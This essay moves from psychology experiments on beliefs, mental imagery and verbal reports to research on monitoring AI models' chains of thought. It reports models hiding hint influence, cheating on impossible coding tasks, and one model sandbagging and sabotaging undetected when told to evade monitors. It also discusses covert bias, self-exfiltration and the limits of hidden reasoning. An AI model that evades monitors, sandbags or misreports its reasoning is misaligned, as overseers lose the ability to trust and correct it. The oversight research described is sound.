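S.A. could reason about other people's false beliefs with almost no grammar. Researchers have also tested infants and apes for this ability by tracking where they look just before somebody acts. In a typical film, an actor sees a ball go into a box, then turns away while a puppet removes it. A viewer who understands that the actor still believes the ball is in the box should look there when the actor turns back.

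In 2007, Southgate, Senju and Csibra reported that most of 20 two-year-olds did this. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues repeated the experiment with 160 children and almost identical films in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, published in 2021. Their team included two of the original researchers. Of the 49 children who met the criteria for inclusion, 22 looked at the correct side first, which is no better than chance.

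The children had also done badly in the warm-up, in which they just had to predict that the actor would reach for a ball where she had seen it go. Only 49 of 90 looked at the correct side. The films therefore do not reliably prompt children to make predictions, so the children's failure in the main test is weak evidence about whether they understand beliefs.

Other methods have had problems too. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) measured how long 18-month-olds looked at an actor's behaviour and could not reproduce earlier results. The infants seemed to have no clear expectation about what someone with a false belief would do. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, worked with many laboratories on an easier test of whether viewers glance differently when an actor knows where something is than when the actor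 does not. The 703 adults did, but the 521 toddlers did not in the way the researchers had predicted.

The evidence from apes has held up somewhat better. *Replication Bayes factors from evidence updating* reanalyses a 2016 study in which 20 of the 30 apes that looked at either box looked first at the one the actor wrongly believed was correct. A result at least that lopsided would occur by chance about one time in ten. A second experiment in the same study gave a clearer result. But an ape could succeed by applying the rule that people search for things where they last saw them, without having a concept of belief.

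Kano, Krupenye and colleagues designed a control for that rule in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*. Some apes learned that they could see through a white cloth barrier close up, while others were given a barrier that looked the same from a distance but was opaque. All of them then watched the same film, in which the actor hid behind such a barrier while someone moved and removed the object. Only the apes that had experienced the opaque barrier spent more time looking where the object had first been. The difference must therefore have come from what the apes knew about the barrier. The result is fragile, because the apes' first looks did not differ between the groups.

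*Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* provides support from a different method. When an experimenter tried to open a box that he wrongly believed contained his object, apes tended to choose the box that really held it. They chose at chance when he did not know where the object was. This is stronger evidence than another eye-tracking result would be, because two unrelated methods are unlikely to share the same flaw.

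### Turning shapes in the mind

Choices and glances show what a subject concluded, but response times can also show something about the steps that led to the conclusion. Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of drawings. Each drawing showed an angular arm made of ten cubes. The adults pulled one lever if both drawings showed the same shape from different angles, and another if the shapes differed.

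The different shapes were mirror images of each other. Otherwise, people could have looked for a feature that only one shape had, such as a longer end piece, and answered without comparing the whole shapes. The shapes were also unfamiliar, so people could not rely on names or memories.

When the two drawings showed the shape at the same angle, people took about one second to say so. The time then rose in a straight line as the angle between them grew, to between four and six seconds at 180 degrees, depending on the person. On average, the time was roughly

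response time in seconds = 1 + angle ÷ 60,

as if people were turning the shape in their heads at 60 degrees a second. That is how the participants themselves described it.

People took no longer when an object was turned in depth than when its drawing was turned on the page. Turning the drawing moves all its lines together, but turning the object in depth changes their lengths and angles, so turns in depth should have taken longer if people were comparing flat drawings. The result suggests that they were working with something that represented a solid object.

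The straight line suggests a picture-like process because a real object has to pass through 60 degrees on its way to 120. If people worked from a description such as "three cubes up, then two to the left", there would be no obvious reason for larger angles to take proportionately longer. In a later experiment, researchers interrupted people partway through an imagined turn by showing them a test shape. People responded fastest if the shape was at the angle they should have reached by then, even if they had never seen it at that angle before. The further the shape was from that angle, the longer they took. They therefore seem to have passed through the angles in between.

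Shepard and Feng (1972), in *A chronometric study of mental paper folding*, used nets like the one in the cube puzzle. People had to decide whether arrows on two edges would meet when the net was folded. They took longer when there were more folds and when each fold carried more squares. In the earlier puzzle, folding D moves one square, but folding C up from B also moves D, which is attached to C. A person who only applied a memorised rule about nets would have no reason to take longer when a fold carried more squares.

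Other processes could produce the rotation result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics thought that people compared the shapes piece by piece instead of turning a whole image. Just and Carpenter tracked people's eyes during a version of the task and attributed the longer times to extra glances between the two shapes. Funt (1983) derived the same linear relation between response time and angle from the constraints on a network of simple processors working in parallel.

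### Kosslyn and Pylyshyn

The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn argued that a mental image is laid out in something like space, so that parts of the image stand for parts of the object and distances within the image stand for distances in the world. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn thought that the mind instead stores structured descriptions, closer to sentences than pictures, and that the feeling of seeing a picture does not show how the mind stores them.

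In *Visual images preserve metric spatial information* (1978), Kosslyn, Ball and Reiser had people memorise a map of an imaginary island. People then pictured the map, focused on one landmark, and pressed a button when they had mentally travelled to another. They took longer when the landmarks were further apart. Kosslyn regarded this as evidence that people were scanning across a picture-like surface.

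Pylyshyn replied in *The imagery debate* (1981) that the instructions had produced the result. People know that travelling further takes longer, so if someone asks them to imagine travelling, they will imagine it taking the right amount of time, whatever format their minds use. When Pylyshyn instead asked people for the compass direction from one landmark to another, distance no longer affected how long they took.

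Finke and Pinker (1982) then found the distance effect without asking anyone to imagine anything. People saw a few dots, the dots vanished, and an arrow appeared. They had to say whether the arrow pointed to where a dot had been, and they took longer when the dot had been further from the arrow. This makes it hard to attribute every distance effect to people following instructions to imagine something. Shepard and Metzler did not tell people to use imagery either, so Pylyshyn's objection applies more strongly to the island experiment than to the one with rotated shapes.

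### Anderson's mimicry argument

In *Arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1978), the psychologist John Anderson argued that behaviour could not settle this dispute. An experiment always tests a format together with the process that works on it, and a change to one can make up for a change to the other.

Suppose that one system encodes what it sees as a picture (step E), transforms the picture (T) and reads off a response (R). Now suppose that there is a translation, f, that turns every picture into a description, with a different description for every different picture. Because no two pictures share a description, we can also translate back, which we can write as f⁻¹. We can then build a second system:

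1. It encodes what it sees as a description, by doing E and then f.
2. It transforms the description by doing f⁻¹, then T, then f.
3. It responds by doing f⁻¹ and then R.

Each translation cancels the one after it, leaving E, T and R. The second system therefore always gives the same response as the first, though it stores only descriptions between steps.

A system that works with descriptions could also reproduce the results on mental rotation. It could describe an L-shaped figure as "one arm of length 3 pointing at 0 degrees, one arm of length 2 pointing at 90 degrees", then repeatedly add one degree to both directions and check for a match. If each round took a sixtieth of a second, its response times would fall on Shepard and Metzler's straight line. It would also pass the interruption test, because halfway through it would hold a description of the figure rotated by half the angle.

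Neither pictures nor descriptions have to turn gradually. A system that can add one degree could also add 120 at once, so the slow version may seem contrived, but a computer can also rotate a picture in a single step by calculating where each point should end up. The straight line follows only if something else about the process forces it to go in small steps, and that assumption can be added to either format.

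Frederick Hayes-Roth and Pylyshyn both published replies in 1979. One of their objections was that translating back and forth takes time and memory, so the second system may give the same answers but at a different speed. This is a good objection to the general recipe, which contains the whole picture system, but it does not affect the L-shaped example, where the process works on the description directly.

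The other main reply is that a theory of the mind has to explain many tasks with the same machinery. A theory that needs a new assumption for every new experiment explains less than one whose original assumptions predicted the results. This is a reason to prefer one pair of format and process over another, but it cannot rule the other out. Anderson defended the argument against both critics, and had accepted from the start that evidence from the brain might settle the question.

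Despite Anderson's argument, people's response times are still strong evidence that they pass through intermediate states representing intermediate angles. The times are much weaker evidence about whether those states are pictures. An overseer who sees only an AI's behaviour is in the same position, although researchers can inspect a model's hidden states far more easily than they can inspect a brain.

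### Testing models in the same way

Researchers have found machine versions of Clever Hans. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues examined a program that seemed good at recognising horses in photographs, but was relying on a source tag that appeared in a corner of many of its training photographs of horses. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the program labelled it a horse.

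Language models pose an additional problem because they are trained on the psychology literature. Unlike an infant, a model may have already seen hundreds of published false-belief tests. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), Ullman took a story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and made the bag transparent. GPT-3.5 still predicted that a person looking at it would think it held chocolate. Kosinski, in *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), therefore gave models credit for a story only if they also got the matched versions right, including ones in which the character knew the truth. GPT-4 passed 75% of 40 such sets. Both models are now old, but the method is still the right one. The altered story has to be one where matching a familiar pattern gives a different answer from tracking the character's beliefs,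 which new wording alone does not ensure.

*Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues, 2022) adapted the looking-time method for a model that had learned to predict what would happen next in simple films of moving objects. Instead of looking time, the researchers measured how far the model's predictions were from what the film then showed. The errors were larger when objects did impossible things, such as passing through each other. The researchers built the impossible films from the same frames as the possible ones, so strange-looking frames could not explain the difference. This is evidence that the model had learned something about how objects behave, but not that it worked through several steps to reach its predictions.

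Errors can help show how a problem was solved, as they did with the three cups. Suppose a model solves cube puzzles by keeping a list of opposite faces. It should almost never accept a cube that shows two opposite faces side by side, but it should do no better than chance at telling the right cube from its mirror image. A model that represents the whole folded cube would have no special trouble with mirror images. Two models could differ in this way and still have the same overall score, so we could learn more about how each one gets its answers from its errors than from its score.

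Response time is harder to use with a standard transformer, because it runs through the same layers for every token. When it answers in one token, a hard question takes no longer than an easy one of the same length. Researchers can instead add hidden steps to a question, such as more folds or more links between a city and the answer, and measure how accuracy changes. They need to keep the length and wording similar, or the model may fail for some other reason. A steady fall in accuracy with each added step would suggest that the model is working through the steps internally. If accuracy stays level, the model may have memorised the answers, or it may have enough layers to complete every step.

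## Reasoning in words and describing one's reasoning in words

Psychologists call what a person says or writes about their own thinking a verbal report, and they have long argued about how far to believe such reports. Overseers of AI models face a similar question, because a model can write out reasoning that its answer depends on, but it can also write a plausible account of reasoning that it did in some other way or never did.

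### Thinking aloud and explaining afterwards

A person multiplying 17 by 45 might think aloud, muttering "seven times 45 is 315, plus 450 is 765". Someone else might work silently and explain the method afterwards. They would then have to remember or reconstruct what they did.

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, complained that psychologists dismissed both reasoning in words and describing one's reasoning in words as "introspection". They proposed treating a verbal report as behaviour to be explained, like a response time or an eye movement. A report can then be good evidence even if it doesn't describe the mind accurately. Suppose a woman solving a sliding-tile puzzle says that she is trying to get the top row right first, and her moves fit this. It is hard to see how she could have made the remark without having that goal. If an experimenter instead asks her whether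 she had the goal, her yes is much weaker evidence, because she could say it without remembering anything.

According to Ericsson and Simon, people can report what they are attending to, which is a handful of items in short-term memory. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 can report intermediate results, such as 315, because they are held there. Nobody can say how they added 3 and 4, because the answer comes straight from long-term memory. Practice makes steps automatic and takes them out of short-term memory, so a skilled person may have less to report about a routine task than a beginner.

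Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbalization by how much work a person does to produce the words:

| Level | What the person does | Example | Predicted effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speaks thoughts that are already in words | Muttering the numbers in a multiplication | None |
| 2 | Puts nonverbal thoughts into words | Describing an imagined cube while folding it | Slower, and the report may be incomplete |
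| 3 | Selects, infers or explains | Giving a reason for each move in a puzzle | The thinking itself may change |

Level 2 matters most for reasoning that is not in words. People who fold a cube's net in their heads while thinking aloud have to find words for each fold. This takes time and attention, so they may stop talking, and so leave gaps in their report, when the folding is hardest. Even a true remark such as "C comes up to the front" leaves out which way up the letter is, which may be what distinguishes the right cube from a wrong one.

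The experiments that Ericsson and Simon review mostly fit these predictions. In one, by Karpf, people had to work out which feature of a pair of letters, such as size or colour, decided the right answer. The 40 people who thought aloud solved about as many problems as the 20 who worked in silence, but took about 50% longer. Another experiment suggests that reports in words can be distorted as well as incomplete. People watched an image whose parts seemed to disappear. Those who reported this in words tended to say that whole, meaningful parts had gone, while those who traced the gaps on an outline did not. Perhaps the speakers reported the gaps that were easy to name.

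Asking for reasons has a larger effect. Gagné and Smith had people solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, and told some of them to give a reason for each move. Those people found shorter solutions and later did better on a harder version. The instruction seems to have made them plan more. Their reasons may have been accurate, but they described thinking that the request had helped to produce.

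Ericsson and Simon are most doubtful about questions such as "How did you do these tasks?" because people may answer from general knowledge of how someone ought to do such a task. Claude seems to have done something similar when it explained how it added 36 and 59 by describing the method taught in schools.

### Explanations that miss the cause

In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson collected cases in which people confidently gave the wrong reasons for what they had done. One was a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, who hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. One solution was to tie a weight to a cord and set it swinging, but few people thought of it. When people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked across the room and casually set a cord swinging. They then typically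 found the solution within 45 seconds.

When Maier asked how they had got the idea, people said things like "It just dawned on me." A psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. After persistent questioning, slightly under a third mentioned the moving cord. Even they may have been guessing, because Maier also showed some people a useless cue, a weight twirling on a cord, before the useful one. All of these people said the useless cue had helped them and denied that the useful one had.

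Nisbett and Wilson's own experiments used more ordinary judgements. They had 81 students memorise pairs of words such as "ocean–moon", which was intended to make them answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled the average frequency of the intended answers from 10% to 20%. Almost none of the students gave the pairs as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

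When asked directly, about a third of participants said that the word pairs had probably affected them. Nisbett and Wilson estimated how many people the pairs had really influenced by subtracting the number who would have given the answer anyway, then compared this estimate with the number who reported an influence. Nobody reported an influence for some words, while for another, about 2.4 times as many people reported one as were estimated to have been influenced. So admitting an influence was not good evidence of being aware of it either.

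In a shop, 52 people judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

We should be careful about how much we conclude from these results. Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong. They also point out that Maier's problem was spatial, and people may find spatial reasoning especially hard to put into words. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that those who use the stockings experiment to show that introspection is untrustworthy misunderstand what introspection is supposed to reveal. Ericsson and Simon similarly object that the experimenters asked people for information they had never attended to, so people had to infer it. A shopper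 who picks the right-hand stockings cannot notice the effect of position, because it only shows up when we compare many shoppers.

This is a good defence of the shoppers, but it does not help an overseer much. An overseer often wants to know what caused a decision, and the person or model that made it may have no access to the cause.

People can also give reasons for a decision they never made. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers sometimes covertly swapped the chosen face for the other. Many people did not notice and explained why they had chosen a face they had turned down. The researchers call this choice blindness. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards counted against the possibility that people had noticed but were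 too embarrassed to say so.

Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, repeated the experiment with jam and tea. Shoppers tried two varieties and picked one. The researchers then secretly switched the containers' contents and asked the shoppers to sample their choice again and explain it. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half.

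Some of the shoppers' reasons, such as a liking for sweet things, may have applied to both jams. But anything they said about the taste of the jam in front of them could not have been why they had chosen the other one.

### Whether putting thoughts into words disrupts them

Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993) note in *Thoughts Beyond Words* that the people in Maier's experiment who could describe building up the solution step by step also reported the hint, while those who felt that the solution came in a flash did not. Problems whose solutions seem to come in a flash are known as insight problems. One example is a riddle about a doctor who sees an injured boy, whose father has just died, and says "This child is my son!" People get stuck until they realize that the doctor is the boy's mother.

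Schooler and colleagues suspected that trying to describe one's thinking would interfere with such solutions. They gave 86 students six insight problems and interrupted each attempt after two minutes. For the next minute and a half, some students wrote down how they had been trying to solve the problem, while others did a crossword. The students who wrote about their thinking solved 35.6% of the problems, and those who did the crossword solved 45.8%.

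A second experiment, with 123 students, included a group that nobody interrupted, to test whether the crossword had helped people by giving them a rest. That group solved 51.2% of the problems, the crossword group 47.5% and the writing group 37.3%. The crossword had not helped, which suggests that the writing did harm. But in both experiments the writing group was already somewhat behind before the interruption. Schooler and colleagues suggest that those students knew they would have to describe their strategies and so started putting them into words early. The early gaps were small, and the one in the first experiment was not statistically significant.

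In two further experiments, Schooler and colleagues found that ordinary thinking aloud also reduced success on insight problems but had no effect on other problems. Later results are mixed. Ball et al. found that thinking aloud did not lower the number of insight problems people eventually solved, but it seemed to hinder them early on. In *Tell Us What You Really Think* (2023), 201 people took a test of verbal trick questions, and thinking aloud did not disrupt their performance.

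The broadest evidence comes from a 2011 meta-analysis by Mark Fox, Anders Ericsson and Ryan Best, which combined 94 comparisons of people who spoke while doing a task with people who did it silently. Plain thinking aloud slowed people down but had almost no effect on how well they did. Asking people to describe or explain their thoughts did change their performance, usually for the better. Ericsson helped to develop the theory that this result supports, but the data come from nearly 3,500 people. Schooler's effect, if real, is probably limited to problems whose solutions come to mind suddenly.

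This is encouraging for oversight, because asking for a running report need not make the thinking worse. But the report may be incomplete, since people can do just as well while thinking aloud and still leave out the step that mattered. Schooler and colleagues cite an older observation that people who talk through an insight problem tend to go quiet just before they solve it.

### The hint test

Like thinking aloud, a model's chain of thought comes before the answer. But a person who thinks aloud could usually have the same thoughts in silence, while a model may need the text to carry results into later forward passes. A model also has no obvious counterpart to short-term memory, so researchers cannot use Ericsson and Simon's theory to predict which steps it can report and have to test this directly.

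They do so much as Maier did. In a hint test, they ask a model a question with and without a cue that points to a particular answer. When the cue changes the answer, they check whether the chain of thought mentions the cue. Faithfulness is how closely the stated reasoning matches what produced the answer, and this test measures one aspect of it.

In an influential 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models a set of worked multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models then became more likely to choose (A) on a new question, and they wrote explanations that supported this answer without mentioning the pattern. Those models had not been trained to reason at length, but in 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models that had been. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time, and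 R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so about 39%.

It is tempting to read these figures as the rate at which the models were honest about their reasoning, but a model may also choose the hinted answer for other reasons. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's comparison of monitors, work through an example. Suppose that a question has four options and a model that has no hint guesses at random. It will pick the option that the hint would have pointed to 25% of the time. With the hint, suppose that it follows the hint in 80% of runs and guesses in the rest. It will then pick the hinted option in

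0.80 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.85

of runs. Researchers see only the 25% and the 85%. They can infer that the hint made the difference in at least 60 of every 85 hinted answers, or about 71%. The true share is 80 out of 85, or about 94%, but they have no way of knowing this. Nor can they tell which individual answers were lucky guesses, for which a chain of thought that ignores the hint would be perfectly accurate.

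Guan and colleagues therefore require a monitor to flag only the minimum share of answers that the hint must have caused. They calculate this minimum by subtraction, as Nisbett and Wilson did for "Tide". They recommend using questions that a model would rarely answer in the hinted way by chance, so that the minimum is close to the actual share.

Simple hints also make a rather harsh test, because a model barely has to think to copy a professor's answer. It doesn't need to write about the hint, so the test mostly measures its tendency to mention the hint anyway. Guan and colleagues include a version in which the hint is encoded and the model must decode it first. They also use more natural cues, such as telling the model that the user is the person whose behaviour it is judging.

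Newer models can still leave out such influences. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, includes a test in which the model diagnoses a patient from case notes. In some runs, the researchers add the patient's own opinion to the notes, and that opinion is always the correct diagnosis. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's chain of thought gave what looked like an independent medical argument. A monitor found the opinion's influence harder to detect in Astra than in OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, even when their chains of thought were of similar length.

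The patient was right, so the influence did no harm here. But a doctor who reads the argument may think the model has independently confirmed the patient's opinion, when the model has partly repeated it. Oddly, Astra's final answers mentioned the patient's opinion more often than those of the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so a monitor that ignored the chain of thought could do better with Astra.

### What an incomplete account can still reveal

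An overseer rarely needs to know everything that went into an answer. Suppose a model solves the cube puzzle and writes nothing about how it folded the net, but does write "the user is hoping for D, so I'll say D". This very incomplete account of the computation still contains what an overseer would most want to know.

Guan and colleagues therefore measure monitorability, one property at a time, instead of faithfulness. A chain of thought can be faithful but not monitorable. In their example, it is written in French, which the monitor does not understand.

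To score a monitor, researchers need to know the right answer about the model, and Guan and colleagues get it in three ways. One is *intervention tests*, such as the hint test, in which researchers change one part of the situation and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

*Process tests* use problems that can be solved in only a few known ways. In one, the model must calculate the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, from how far it travels and how long it lives. Experts listed three methods, each using particular results from the theory of relativity. If a model gets the answer right, it almost certainly used one of those methods, and the monitor has to find that method in the text. These tests come closest to checking the reasoning itself. They would fail if a model used a method the experts had missed, which becomes more likely as models get better at mathematics.

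*Outcome-property tests* measure whether a monitor detects something that researchers can establish from the outcome. For example, researchers may give a model a programming task that is impossible to do honestly. If the code passes the checks anyway, the model must have cheated, and the researchers can see whether the monitor detected the cheating.

Guan and colleagues combine a monitor's successes and failures into a score called g-mean²:

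g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is how often the monitor flags cases that have the property, and the true negative rate is how often it doesn't flag cases that lack it. Hint tests use a modified version of these rates to account for lucky guesses.

Suppose that a model attempts 1,000 impossible tasks and cheats on 100 of them. The monitor flags 80 of the 100 cases of cheating and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 honest attempts. Its true positive rate is 80 ÷ 100 = 0.80, and its true negative rate is 855 ÷ 900 = 0.95. The score is

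0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76.

A monitor that tossed a coin would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that never flagged anything would score 0. Yet the monitor that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 90%, because it would be right about the 900 honest attempts. The working monitor's accuracy is only slightly higher, at 93.5%. Accuracy also changes with how often a model cheats. If another model cheated half the time and the monitor had the same two rates, its accuracy would fall to 87.5%, but its g-mean² would still be 0.76. Researchers can therefore use g-mean² to compare models that misbehave at different rates.

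The score does not show how many of a monitor's alarms would be false in ordinary use. If one attempt in 1,000 involved cheating, the same monitor would raise about 50 false alarms for every real case. Guan and colleagues expect fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic than in their tests, but did not calibrate their monitors for that traffic.

By this score, longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. A developer can therefore use a smaller model and let it reason for longer, which gives up little ability but uses more computing power. Asking the model follow-up questions and showing the monitor the reasoning behind its replies also helped in many tests. By Ericsson and Simon's standards, replies to direct questions are weaker evidence than unprompted remarks, but they can still improve a monitor's predictions.

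The monitors' clearest failures came in tasks where a tool or some essential information was missing and the model claimed to have finished anyway. Such a lie takes hardly any reasoning, so the text may contain no sign of it. In most of the other tests of misbehaviour, Guan and colleagues found that the monitor's apparent misses were mainly mistakes in the labels.

These results support using chains of thought that are not fully faithful, but only for the properties that researchers have tested. A chain of thought that reliably shows cheating on code might not show that a model favours one user over another. The results are also specific to the models studied. GPT-6 Astra's chains of thought are less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's in OpenAI's version of the same tests, mostly because they are shorter and more often empty or nearly so. The difference largely disappears among chains of thought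 of similar length, except in the test with the patient's opinion.

### Writing to order

All of this assumes that a model is not shaping its chain of thought for the reader. People who think aloud have little time to edit their words, which is one reason to trust those words more than a prepared explanation. Researchers have tried to find out whether something similar holds for models by measuring controllability, a model's ability to shape its chain of thought as instructed while still solving the task.

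OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, reports on 13 models that were given questions along with instructions about their reasoning, such as to write it in lowercase. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They generally understood the instructions, since they often wrote that they were failing to follow them and then kept failing. Larger models complied somewhat more often. Longer reasoning made compliance harder, and in one small open model, compliance fell more than tenfold during training. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised compliance only slightly.

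OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time, but said that it did not know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low. Six months later, they had risen sharply. OpenAI compared its models on chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, since longer ones are harder to control:

| Model | Chains of thought that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
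| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Astra's controllability also increased during training, which OpenAI had not seen in its earlier models. The company is fairly confident that it did not cause this by directly grading the chain of thought in any significant way, and is still looking for the reason. As its controllability increased, Astra also got better at solving problems without writing anything.

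In one example, OpenAI asked Astra which official was known by a certain nickname and told it to think about something else. Its chain of thought described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, and then it gave the right answer. This shows that the text can be unrelated to how Astra arrived at an answer. But recalling a name takes little reasoning, so Astra didn't need the text to answer this question.

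A model could be good at following a user's instructions without ever trying to hide something from an overseer, so OpenAI uses controllability as an early warning. A high score removes one reason to trust the text, because we can no longer say that the model couldn't disguise its reasoning if it tried.

OpenAI also tested this more directly by telling Astra to avoid detection. The model could then deliberately do badly on tests without being caught by monitors designed to look for that, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. However, OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal reasoning that a task requires inside text about something else. The risk therefore seems to lie mainly in tasks that a model can do without writing its reasoning down.

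## How much a text model can work out without writing

If a model can hide only the reasoning it can do without writing, an overseer needs to know how much that is. Researchers estimate it by counting the steps a network can take before it has to produce a token, and by testing models on problems without letting them write out their working. The number of steps has grown slowly in recent years, but models can now solve much harder problems without writing.

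### The need argument

Korbak and colleagues gave the argument that long reasoning has to show up in the text. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. A seriously harmful plan takes a long chain of reasoning, in which each step depends on the one before.
2. A single forward pass has room for only a limited number of such steps.
3. To continue the chain in later forward passes, the model has to write intermediate results as tokens.
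4. Those tokens mean roughly what a human reader would take them to mean.
5. So part of the reasoning behind a seriously harmful plan will appear in text that an overseer can read.

The argument is about dependent steps because these cannot happen at the same time. A forward pass does an enormous number of calculations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence. Similarly, forty teachers can mark forty exam papers in the time it takes to mark one, but they cannot speed up a calculation in which every line uses the result of the line above.

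Mathematics gives some support to the idea that planning takes many dependent steps. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind cite a result about planning when actions have partly random effects. If some widely believed conjectures are true, shallow networks cannot solve such problems in general as the problems get larger. But a particular harmful plan could be short, or a model could remember one from its training data instead of working it out.

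A model may also misbehave without much of a plan. An agent on a long job runs thousands of forward passes, and a thought like "the user would object to this" takes so little computation that the model could recompute it in each one. The model could then keep acting on the thought without writing it down.

Ordinary transformers must pass results through written tokens, but some other designs carry them forward as vectors. Whether the tokens mean what they seem to mean depends on training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think that learning to imitate human writing has so far shaped the chain of thought more than later training, which rewards a model for solving problems whether or not people can follow its reasoning. They warn that this may change if developers do much more of the later training.

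Even if every premise is true, a model's written reasoning could help it carry out a plan without revealing the plan. The blog post *Astra is hard to monitor* makes this point against OpenAI's suggestion that the risk lies mainly in tasks a model can do without a chain of thought. It compares the model to a revolutionary whose notebook the secret police will read, but who can still use it to write down train times and the price of eggs.

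Suppose a model books business travel and secretly favours one airline. It may need to write out the flights, prices and connections to find a sensible itinerary, and an honest model would write the same things. The bias takes only one small step, when the model chooses between two flights that are about equally good. Bürger and colleagues pointed out that a model can need text for a task without needing it for the part that worries the overseer.

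I think this objection narrows the argument without defeating it.

A model's written reasoning has to show a harmful plan when the harmful part needs long reasoning of its own and that reasoning would look out of place in honest work. Working out how to copy itself out of its developer's control would probably meet both conditions, while favouring an airline would not.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues express the limit on dependent steps as a number called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of computation a model can do without passing through a step that people can read. They treat everything from the prompt to the end of the answer as one large circuit of simple operations that pass numbers to one another. They then mark the readable points, which in an ordinary language model are the tokens, and find the longest route between one readable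 point and the next.

Each operation may combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a simple function to one number. Additions that can happen at the same time count as one step. Adding eight numbers therefore takes three steps: the first adds them in pairs, the second adds the four subtotals in pairs, and the third adds the last two. In general, adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

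Take a tiny network with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output:

- In the first layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies a function, which takes 2 steps.
- In the next layer, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step), adds them up (2 steps) and applies a function (1 step), which makes 4.
- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step) and adds them up (2 steps), which makes 3.

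The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The formal definition is

depth = the minimum, over all circuits that compute the same function, of the longest path through the circuit.

The measure uses the minimum depth because any calculation can be written in a needlessly long way. It counts only circuits of a reasonable size, since a giant table listing the right output for every possible input would make any network look shallow.

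Nobody can search through every possible circuit, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper limit from the way a network is built. For Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, the limit is

4,370 + 8 × log₂ T,

where T is the number of tokens in the text. With 32,768 tokens, log₂ T is 15 and the limit is 4,490 steps. Doubling the length of the text adds only eight more. Gemma 3 27B is about 27 times as large, but its limit of 11,662 is only 2.6 times as high. Making a model bigger therefore adds much less to its depth than to its size.

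Changing how results move from one forward pass to the next can add far more depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues work out how depth grows in several designs. Here L is the number of layers, D is the number of values in a hidden state, and K is the number of continuous thoughts, which are hidden states that the model takes as its next input in place of a word.

| Design | How results reach later tokens | Depth grows in proportion to |
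|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Only written tokens take them back to the first layer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | Each layer hands a hidden state on to the next token | (L + T) × log D |
| Transformer with continuous thoughts | The final hidden state becomes the next input | K × L × (log T + log D) |
| Model that stores vectors in a lasting memory | Later conversations can build on the stored vectors | No fixed limit |

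Text length matters much more in a recurrent network than in a transformer, because a chain of computation can run along the whole text without ever depending on a written word. With 100 layers (L) and 10,000 tokens (T), that chain can be L + T = 10,100 steps long. In a model with a lasting memory, the chain has no fixed limit, because the model can keep reading a vector, working on it and storing it again.

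All these figures depend on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the step in question, or whether training pushed that step to resemble human writing. They accept that either check involves judgement. Even if every step is readable, an overseer might not understand why the model changed one into the next. This could happen with models that draft a whole passage at once and revise it repeatedly.

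*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter rule that a developer can apply before training a model. A step counts as readable if the model originally learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, and nobody has since added outputs that lack a meaning people understand or changed the model to treat the outputs as a different kind of data. Feeding the model the sum of several word vectors would break the rule, because that sum does not correspond to anything in ordinary text.

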